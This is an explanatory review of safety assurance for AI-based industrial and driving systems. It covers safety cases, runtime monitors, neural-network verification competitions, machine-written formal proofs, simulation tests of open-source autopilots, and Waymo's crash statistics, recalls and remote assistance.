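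A safety case collects this evidence into one argument, usually made up of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. For the reactor, the top claim might be that the plant is safe enough to run overnight without an operator. Two claims would support it. The first is that the fallback recovers the tank from any temperature up to 178°C, with calculations and laboratory runaways as evidence. The second is that no likely fault leaves both the controller and the monitor without reliable readings, with wiring diagrams and failure records as evidence. Setting out the second claim this way lets an assessor challenge it, though it doesn't make the claim true.

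*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI undermines several assumptions behind traditional safety cases. Developers discover what a large model can do after training instead of specifying it beforehand. Testers often have no agreed right answers to check a system against, so they argue that it is no worse than the one it replaces. A supplier may update a model without telling the plant that uses it. The paper offers reusable templates, a system that ties each claim to current measurements, and a classification of claims, arguments and evidence.

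The templates suit some industrial systems better than others. A small reactor controller has a numerical specification and no hidden capabilities, so the traditional safety case needs fewer changes than their account suggests. Their points apply fully when a plant consults a supplier's language model. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, so it provides no evidence yet about machinery.

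### Keeping the argument true after release

Older engineering practice treats a system as finished until the next design change. Newer software practice links development and operation in a loop, which the National Academies committee would like to use to find gaps in the training of learned systems. Ideally, the system would detect an unfamiliar input, respond safely, and save the input for retraining.

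The monitor helps here because each intervention is a recorded near miss. A hundred reactors with the controller described above would log nearly 900 interventions a year, enough to measure the controller's error rate quite accurately and to identify the conditions that cause trouble. But the log contains only the unsafe commands that the monitor caught. To learn about the ones it missed, engineers need a separate check that controls nothing, such as a spare thermometer whose readings they compare with those of the other thermometers every week.

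The safety case also needs a rule for which claims to check again after each retraining. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating AI agents, found that most work on monitoring describes local safeguards. No complete system yet connects the requirements with simulation results, operating records and documents that an auditor can check, so the traceability that made the traditional process work is still mostly missing.

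### Autonomics and Sifakis's agent architecture

Harel, Marron and Sifakis doubt that such repairs are enough. In the 2020 journal version of *Autonomics*, they argue that more sensors and more test cases won't settle some of the questions autonomous systems raise. A customer might ask whether a robot that parks cars would notice a child left on the back seat, and what it would do then. A worker who drops a contact lens in front of a factory delivery vehicle needs a way to stop it at once, because its sensors can't detect the lens. The vehicle's owner may want it to pass a stop sign, carefully, for an urgent delivery, while the manufacturer has programmed it never to do so.

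"Autonomics: In search of a foundation for next-generation autonomous systems" calls for research to build a public foundation, controlled by the research community, of recommended methods, tools, open-source examples and reliable ways to choose between designs. The foundation would leave accepted systems engineering unchanged and start with three problems. Engineers need ways to specify behaviour when the surroundings are unpredictable, to analyse systems that share those surroundings with people and other machines, and to combine machine learning with models that they can run and inspect.

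Sifakis has since worked out a structure for the individual machine, which he calls an agent. At its centre is a memory that holds the agent's picture of the world, its goals, the rules it must obey and the values it uses to weigh one aim against another. Around it are three modules:

- The perception module turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings and checks it against what the agent knows. A traffic light where the map shows no junction might raise a warning.
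- The reactive module works out how others could respond to each possible action, as a chess player does, and plans accordingly.
- The proactive module watches the agent's own condition and creates new goals, such as recharging when the battery is low.

Sifakis separates goals that an agent must respect at every moment, such as never colliding, from goals that it can drop once achieved, such as arriving. He argues that learning by trial and error suits only the second kind, because it maximises average reward, which a rare collision hardly changes. Explicit goals and rules would also help investigators find out whether a car ran a red light because it failed to detect the light or because it gave priority to something else, two faults that need different repairs.

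Sifakis presents the architecture as a theoretical model. He hopes that explicit knowledge will make up for weak guarantees about learned parts, and describes this as "not a proven solution". The architecture's weakest point may be the memory, on which every module depends. Language models that translate questions into database queries are right less than 90 percent of the time, and even at 90 percent, ten queries in a row would all succeed only 35 percent of the time. This assumes that nothing catches an error, so a well-built agent should do better, but not by enough to approach a failure rate of 10⁻⁸.

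Researchers have tested parts of similar designs. The traffic rules that Sifakis co-developed come with proofs, though they assume that positions and speeds are known. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and has separate parts for sensing, planning and control. Its developers verified properties of the networks that interpret sonar images, along with some aspects of the complete loop. The vehicle is a useful precedent at research scale, but it lacks most of the functions Sifakis wants the memory to perform.

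### Modular or end-to-end

The alternative, called an end-to-end design, is to train one network that takes in camera images and puts out steering and braking commands. Sifakis sees developers gradually moving from end-to-end to modular designs, but Tesla moved in the opposite direction in 2024, when it replaced hundreds of thousands of lines of hand-written driving code with a single trained network.

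There are serious arguments for end-to-end designs. Any description passed between modules leaves something out. A list of objects with positions and speeds may omit the glance over the shoulder that shows a cyclist is about to turn, so the planner can't use it. Zheng and colleagues, who favour modules, accept that information can be lost at each boundary. Training the whole network together also improves its driving, whereas training a perception module separately improves its labelling, even of objects that don't matter for driving. And a single network improves with more data, without engineers having to foresee every category of object and write rules for it. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar general trade-off, in which explicit rules are usually easier to verify and learned behaviour usually scales better.

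An end-to-end design removes the intermediate outputs to which engineers could attach requirements. For example, they cannot directly test "Detect any solid object within 60 metres" on a network that reports no objects. Developers can train the network to report objects as well as steer, which helps with diagnosis, but this does not ensure that the steering depends on those reports.

The Simplex architecture makes the choice between a modular controller and a single network less important in some systems. The reactor's monitor needs only the temperature, the pressure and the commanded valve setting, so it works equally well with either. But a car's monitor needs the positions of obstacles, and if it gets them from the car's own steering network, a single fault can again affect both the steering and the monitor. An end-to-end driving system with a runtime monitor therefore still needs a separate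 perception system, with its own contract and failure rate.

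## Controlled experiments on proof tools and on AI at work

Verification researchers have compared their tools in an open competition every year since 2020, using identical problems and rented hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, earns none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

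The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, which ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million for an image classifier. Most sets of problems had a total time limit of about six hours or less, which usually left a tool between 20 seconds and a few minutes per problem. The competition grew to 30 sets of problems in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 sets and eight teams for the previous year.

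The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a group led from the University of Illinois. It computes straight-line bounds on a graphics processor and combines them with case splitting. It settled 3,164 of the main-track problems, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182 others.

That percentage depends on which problems were chosen, and competitors had a large say in the choice. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 problem sets in the main track, sometimes with collaborators, and entrants voted on which sets to include. One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, also entered a deliberately simple program that looks for a violation and then tries linear bounds without splitting any neurons. It settled 46 percent of the problems. It found 85 percent as many violations as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs, so finding a fault in these networks is much easier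 than proving there is none.

The winner's results on six of the sets show where the difficulty lies.

| Task | Network parameters | Average time allowed | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for drones | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1.5 minutes | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
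| Distance to the vehicle ahead, from generated images | 0.5 to 68 million | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Digits and small photographs, short time limit | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |

### The aircraft networks and other industrial problems

The 45 neural networks for drones on which Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex in 2017 are now the field's standard industrial test, known as ACAS Xu. The competition checks four properties on every network and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, a single check could take days, and some never finished. The improvement comes from faster hardware and better bounds.

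The networks violate 47 of the 186 properties, so a perfect score for the tools does not mean that the networks are safe. Most of the violations probably concern the rule about distant, slow aircraft, which the Reluplex team had decided the networks could acceptably break. Even with faster tools, people still have to decide which violations are acceptable.

The set of problems on simple control systems is the closest to the reactor. Each network in it combines the controller with the equations of the machine it controls, whose state is described by two to six numbers. The verifier has to cover every state in a bounded range, whereas most of the image problems cover only inputs close to one example. Three tools settled all 12 problems, half of them by finding a violation. A learned controller that reads temperature, pressure and feed rate is therefore well within reach of current tools, provided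 the equations describe the tank correctly.

Collins Aerospace contributed the problems on remaining life because it expects certification authorities to require this kind of assessment before they approve learned components in aircraft. Its networks forecast when a part will wear out, as in Lee's factory examples. The properties require that small sensor errors change the forecast only slightly, that a steady shift in a reading moves the forecast in the expected direction, and that readings in certain ranges produce forecasts in certain ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 problems. Another set, from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, tests whether the settings that networks predict for running a power grid stay within limits on voltage and line loading when demand changes a little.

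### Why pictures remain harder

The verification problems that use generated images follow the approach that the National Academies committee suggested for fog. Researchers trained a generator to draw camera images of a vehicle from a requested distance and four other numbers that control the rest of the scene, then connected it to a network that estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges. Because there are only five inputs, the best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, even though the networks have up to 68 million parameters. They proved that the estimate stays close enough in 8 problems and found that it strays too far in 12. The images are at most 64 pixels square, and a proof covers only the images that this generator can draw.

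Most of the other image problems concern small changes to individual pixels. Kaulen contributed 60 of them, using six classifiers that he had trained to make such proofs possible. One of these classifiers correctly labels 84 percent of small photographs in ten categories. For 66 percent, α,β-CROWN can also prove that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel. A similar classifier that has to withstand changes of up to 8 levels labels only 57 percent correctly, and its labels provably stay correct under such changes for only 35 percent. The network in the 2016 random-label experiment, which was not trained to withstand such changes, correctly labelled 86 percent of the same kind of photographs.

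This is a lot to give up for protection against changes that a person would hardly notice. The proofs are also slow. With up to 1,000 seconds for each photograph, the tool left as many as 14 percent of the photographs undecided for one of the classifiers. In the competition it settled 38 of the 60 problems. The competition's object detector works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, or about 8,000 values, while a modest colour photograph has 1.8 million.

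### Whether the tools themselves are right

A verifier is a program and may contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one answer from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. They can usually recognise a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so they would miss a mistake that every tool makes. To catch such mistakes, the competition includes 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, and another set in which the designers hid violations that standard searches rarely find. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

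Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the real network runs on rounded ones. In 2026 the organisers ran every claimed violation through one fixed version of the standard software, and they needed a separate category for violations that hold only within a tolerance of 0.0001. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) adds that verification tools for networks cannot rule out faults in the software that runs the network. It proposes checking that code directly, and provides 912 test cases with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. For the reactor, a proof about the mathematical network would not protect against a bug in the program that evaluates it.

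Perhaps the most surprising entry was Vibecheck, which finished second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. One of the researchers, Stanley Bak, helps organise the competition and proposed several of its problem sets, so he knew the tests well. Vibecheck mostly combines techniques that others had published over the previous decade. Even so, it nearly matched a tool that a large team had spent years building, which is direct evidence that AI can speed up the development of verification tools.

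### Machine-written proofs of ordinary software

Proofs about ordinary software have a longer history. The usual reference point is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4's 8,700 lines of C code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work.

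Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source code with very large numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 1.5 million per library.

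The project started from tests that already existed. A fuzz test is a small program that takes any string of bytes and feeds it to a library, while a testing tool tries millions of strings in search of a crash. The work then proceeded as follows:

1. Claude turned each test into a formal specification, for example that no input up to a set size makes the program crash with a memory error.
2. It wrote a proof about the compiled machine code, so the result does not depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly.
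3. Rocq, a separate proof checker, accepted or rejected the proof.
4. If the code turned out to have a bug, Claude repaired the code and wrote a proof for the new version.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news account in Russian, reports coverage of 239 entry points, where outside data can enter a library. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running on a model of the Linux operating system. Each proof holds only for the property, input sizes and assumptions written into it. Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, conditions that random testing would almost never supply.

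The comparison with 20 person-years needs care because the seL4 team proved something much stronger. Their proof shows that the kernel's code does what a complete specification of the kernel requires, while the library proofs only rule out certain kinds of failure. A decompression library could return the wrong file every time and still be proven never to crash with a memory error. That property is also unusually easy to specify, because the same specification applies to every program.

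No person could read 180 million lines of proof, but Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that nobody needs to. A proof checker is a small program that rejects every invalid step, including any that a language model writes. This argument holds for the proof but not for the specification, which somebody still has to write. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

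*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications, asking them to write both the program and its proof. This gives a success rate, which a collection of 123 finished libraries does not. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automated proof, 44 percent in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Models have improved a good deal since those results from September 2025, so the differences between languages are probably more informative now than the percentages. A plant that wants machine-written proofs may do well to choose a language with strong automatic provers.

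Proofs can also need upkeep even when the code has not changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory-copying code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. A newer version of the proof tool could no longer complete the proof. He estimated that the repair would take him several days, and set an AI agent to work on it instead. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools, so he has an interest in the outcome. But the problem is real for industry, where equipment can run for decades and outlast many versions of the software that checked it.

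In industrial AI, these methods apply most naturally to the trusted part of a monitored system. The reactor's monitor is ordinary code with a numerical specification, and AI could now help prove that it never crashes and always switches to the fallback in time. The limit to single-threaded programs is an obstacle even for this code, because plant controllers often run several tasks at once and must respond to signals that arrive at any moment.

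Perception is much further away. The neural networks that process camera images usually run on graphics processors, which carry out thousands of calculations in parallel, so the project's method would first have to cover that kind of code. Even then, the proof would show that the program multiplies and adds the right numbers without crashing, but not that it notices every pedestrian, because there is still no formula that defines a pedestrian.

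### Four autopilots in simulated traffic

Sifakis's claim that a car may pass a difficult scene and fail an easier one has some experimental support. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of four open-source autopilots: Baidu's Apollo, Autoware, and those that come with the driving simulators Carla and LGSVL. The test simulator gave each autopilot the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles, so the experiment tested driving decisions and left out the hard problem of perception.

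The team used four kinds of scene: merging into traffic, changing lanes, crossing a junction with a yield sign, and crossing one with traffic lights. Except at the lights, each scene involved a vehicle approaching with right of way. Another vehicle stood beyond the crossing point and could block the way out. The team used each car's braking and acceleration to calculate the smallest gaps at which going ahead is safe. It then varied the gaps and the car's initial speed, and added closely spaced tests wherever an autopilot switched from waiting to going. Every scene allowed at least one safe choice, so the situation alone could not explain a crash.

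One lane change shows why random testing misses such faults. The Carla autopilot was travelling at 5 metres per second with a clear road beyond the obstacle. It waited when the approaching vehicle was up to 18.8 metres away and went ahead safely when the distance was 25.6 metres or more. It crashed in the tests between those distances. It should have waited, because the calculation shows that it needed 31.5 metres. If testers placed the approaching vehicle at random anywhere within 320 metres, only about one scene in fifty would fall in the range where the autopilot crashed.

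Across 14,506 scenes the team recorded 3,962 failures, or 27 percent.

| Scene | Apollo | Autoware | Carla | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Changing lanes | 33.3% | 0% | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| Yield sign | 55.4% | 38.8% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| Traffic lights | 27.9% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% |

The zeros in the table come from overly cautious driving. Autoware never changed lanes in any of its 381 lane-change scenes, and Carla often failed to cross at traffic lights when it could have. Failures also differ in severity. About 1,400 were collisions, while most of the yield-sign failures were traffic-rule violations, such as entering the junction while another vehicle was in it. Most of Apollo's lane-change failures were software faults.

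The 27 percent is not a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the team deliberately concentrated its tests where autopilots go wrong. Neural networks are also not necessarily to blame for the failures. Li and colleagues note that erratic behaviour can come from networks but may simply result from careless design.

The finding on easier scenes is narrower than Sifakis's general statement. The test method assumes that an autopilot is rational, meaning that if it goes ahead safely at one gap, it will also do so at a larger one, and if it waits safely at one gap, it will also wait at a smaller one. Under that assumption, a few tests at the critical distances cover all the easier cases. Apollo broke the safety part of this rule in lane changes at 15 metres per second, where it waited safely at some gaps but was unsafe at smaller ones. When merging at the same speed, it went ahead at one gap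 but waited at a larger one, which is inefficient but not unsafe.

The paper's detailed results include another case, in Carla's lane changes at 5 metres per second. With the approaching vehicle 25 metres away, the car changed lanes safely when the vehicle in front was 25 to 40 metres ahead, but crashed when that vehicle was 45 metres or more ahead, even though the car had more room. There are only a handful of such cases among thousands of scenes, but each one contradicts the reasoning that lets testers skip the easier scenes, and nobody can tell beforehand which autopilot, speed or manoeuvre will produce one.

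Li and colleagues conclude that designers should keep traditional methods for driving decisions and use AI only for perception. The evidence supports the weaker claim that decision software should behave predictably enough to test, however it was made. This condition would probably be harder to meet with an end-to-end network, but the experiment did not include one.

The autopilots in the study also date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them drives a commercial robotaxi. Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that industrial systems are developed more carefully, and reply that their results match what happens on real roads. They thank engineers at Huawei for independent experimental results that confirmed the theory. They have published their simulator, maps and configured autopilots, so other teams can repeat the tests on newer versions and see whether the dangerous bands still exist.

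### What a set of trials can measure

Tests of AI agents that plan maintenance or write controller code, and of robot arms that handle parts, usually produce a success rate over repeated attempts. These tests are good for measuring progress, but they require more attempts as systems improve and the differences between them shrink. A laboratory needs about 80 attempts with each robot to tell a 60 percent success rate from an 80 percent one, and about 430 with each to tell 90 percent from 95 percent.

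Repetition also matters because a benchmark that runs each task once cannot distinguish between two very different systems with the same score. An agent that scores 90 percent might always complete nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth, in which case engineers can identify the tasks it fails and avoid assigning them to it. Or it might fail at random on one attempt in ten at every task. It would then complete the same task eight times in a row only 43 percent of the time, and engineers could not prevent the failures by excluding particular tasks.

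Controlled tests are also good at exposing specific faults. Anyone can reproduce a counterexample to a network property or a lane change that ends in a crash, and engineers can rerun the same case after every update.

Very low failure rates are harder to demonstrate. A robot arm that completes 100 out of 100 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 600 parts an hour, that would mean 18 failures an hour. A laboratory that ran the arm day and night for a year without a dangerous failure could claim only that the rate is below 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That bound is more than 30 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level.

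The driving scenes give no better figure. Suppose an improved autopilot passed all 14,506 scenes, and a car meets such a scene once in 100 hours. The result would support a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 200 times Sifakis's target. This estimate also assumes that the scenes are a random sample of the difficult situations on real roads, but the team chose them to find faults that random sampling misses.

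## Observation of deployed systems and surveys of firms

Robotaxis are the strongest evidence against waiting for new foundations. They drive through city traffic with nobody at the wheel, so they are autonomous systems in Sifakis's sense, and their makers put them on the road without a formula for how pedestrians behave or a proof covering the complete car. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service. Google began the work in 2009, and the driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

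### How often robotaxis crash

Waymo compares its crash record with an estimate of how average human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
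| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo could easily have had three by chance when six or eight would be expected. But the usual 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three ends just below nine, and even nine crashes would be about 85 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. The result has also held steady as the miles accumulated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison at 7.1 million miles that already found 80 percent fewer injury crashes.

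The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crash reports that robotaxi companies sent to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 to the police. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymos. TechSpot gives the Waymo rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68 percent.

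IIHS found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Waymo had 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where it had driven few miles.

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews individual reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 24, someone ran into the Waymo from a different direction, often while it was standing still. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four. Waymo wrote the reports, so some caution is warranted, though hitting a stationary car from behind leaves little room for interpretation.

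Rear-end crashes are also where Waymo improves least on human drivers. Its data include 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against 169 expected for human drivers, and 15 intersection crashes with injuries, against 404 expected. A car has little control over the driver behind it but can avoid stopping unexpectedly, and most of Waymo's own mistakes in the 78 crashes were bad stops. In one case, a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

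The stranded car had no safe state to fall back on. Waymo's comparison also excludes the crash. Police records don't count a vehicle that nothing touched, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which its own car had no contact. This rule is reasonable for both sides of the comparison, but it omits the kind of harm a stranded robotaxi is most likely to cause.

### How the human baseline was chosen

The human figures come from state police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them by where in each city its cars drive, because crowded districts have more crashes. The human rate of injury crashes depends heavily on location, at 6.71 per million miles in the San Francisco comparison and 1.95 in Phoenix.

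Waymo also adjusts the human rate of injury crashes upward, because people don't report about 32 percent of them. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage, if anything.

Comparisons can also mislead when their units differ. American drivers had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make a robotaxi that drives exactly like a person look almost twice as dangerous.

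Perhaps the more serious objection is that "human drivers" include drunk ones, tired ones and people in old cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re addressed part of this by analysing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. Waymo has no equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

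The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Miller (2026) quotes an Impact NYC report which found that Waymos have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars but "a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or fatality". Miller calls the claim wrong. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare it with taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Either position is hard to establish firmly, because Waymo's rate rests on three serious crashes and the comparison group is professional drivers in slow Manhattan traffic.

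### Whether the miles are enough for a claim about deaths

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and says it has driven too few miles to separate the two with statistical significance.

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles they require if there are no deaths, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The result therefore depends on whether to count deaths that Waymo did not cause. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane. One such death is a third of the expected total. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural highways where Waymo does not drive.

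Waymo worked around the shortage of miles by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human failings that a computer does not share, such as speeding and drunkenness, but weaker evidence about fatal mistakes that only a computer would make, since no human crash record contains them.

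Software updates limit the evidence further. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, which it defends as normal practice in vehicle safety research. Quartz (2026) reports more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet was adding about four million a week in the spring. If a release stayed in service for two months, the fleet would drive roughly 34 million miles on it. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 128 injury crashes, seven serious ones and 0.4 deaths. Data from a fleet this large can therefore show within weeks whether an update has made injuries more common, but not whether it has made deaths more common.

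In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026), the transport writer David Zipper concludes that the question is still open, and adds that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. He is right that the question is open for deaths, but the evidence on injuries is now too strong to say the same on the streets where Waymo operates. Carol Flannagan, who studies crash data at the University of Michigan, has endorsed comparing robotaxis directly with human drivers, and Waymo quotes her as pointing to the consistency of the results across cities.

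Waymo's cars are far safer than the human drivers they replace, but they still miss Sifakis's target by a wide margin. At 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. Three crashes with serious injuries in that time is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 30 times his limit of 10⁻⁸, even before counting failures that hurt nobody. The rate for the human drivers in the comparison is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 500 times the limit.

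### Recalls, closed lanes and school buses

Waymo's worst problems in 2025 and 2026 arose where something temporary overrides the normal rules of the road, such as a stop arm on a bus, a row of cones or a police officer's hand signals. Most did not involve crashes.

| Situation | What happened | Response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and 6 in Atlanta | Recall of over 3,000 vehicles, December 2025 | New federal inquiry, November 2026, because most violations came after the fix |
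| Flooded roads | A car slowed but did not stop before deep water, April 2026 | Recall of 3,791 vehicles | Service paused in Texas and Georgia in May |
| Closed freeway lanes | At least 13 entries into construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco | Freeway service paused in May, recall of 3,871 vehicles in June | More entries in November, then a California ban |
| Police directing traffic | A collision after an officer who had waved the car on was briefly hidden from view | Recall, with the update completed on 6 November 2026 | |

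*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the school bus inquiry and includes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026) gives the flood figures, and *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (Motor1, 2026) gives those for construction zones.

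Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from every freeway in the state, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three robotaxis had driven into one active construction closure near Burlingame, despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after similar incidents in May. Waymo stopped freeway service nationwide. It announced a further recall on 20 November but still had no remedy, The Straits Times reported. Nobody was hurt in any of the closed lanes.

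These cases are more relevant to the argument about foundations than the crash rates are. With school buses and closed lanes, Waymo identified a fault, changed the software and said it had fixed the problem, but the fault came back. Repairs to learned perception are hard to check, and no set of tests can include every arrangement of cones. Waymo responded more cautiously to flooding. It tightened its weather rules and changed its maps, narrowing the operational design domain instead of relying on the car to judge the water.

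The Burlingame closure also shows that vehicles across a fleet can fail in the same way. Federal regulators estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the flooding defect. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they rarely make the same one at the same place and time. During a power cut in San Francisco, robotaxis shut down on the streets, which added to the disruption. Crash rates per mile don't show whether failures are linked, because they count each one separately.

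Emergency services have similar complaints. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or did not respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In Austin, on 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped across the road and held up responders to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it (Land Line, *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*, 2026). The agency's head called the problem a "functional insufficiency" (KJZZ, 2026), the engineering term for a hazard in a system where nothing has broken. Crash statistics do not record ambulance delays, even when they harm patients.

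These complaints are hard to weigh because none includes a comparison with human drivers. Federal investigators studying a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January found that five other vehicles had passed the same bus while it was stopped. People also drive into closed lanes and block fire engines. The evidence suggests that Waymo has a recurring weakness in these situations, but it doesn't show that robotaxis handle them worse than the average driver.

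### The people behind the driverless car

The Austin school bus incident also showed how much a robotaxi may depend on people. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, as it should have. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

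Waymo says that its remote assistants never drive its cars and only give advice, which a car can reject. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, are on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often such assistants step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

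The staffing figures limit how much remote help the cars can receive. Seventy people supply 4,200 minutes of attention an hour, or 1.4 minutes for each of 3,000 cars. That is too little for staff to be secretly driving the cars remotely, but enough to answer about eight ten-second requests per car each hour. In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants may be an important safety backup and objects mainly to the secrecy around them.

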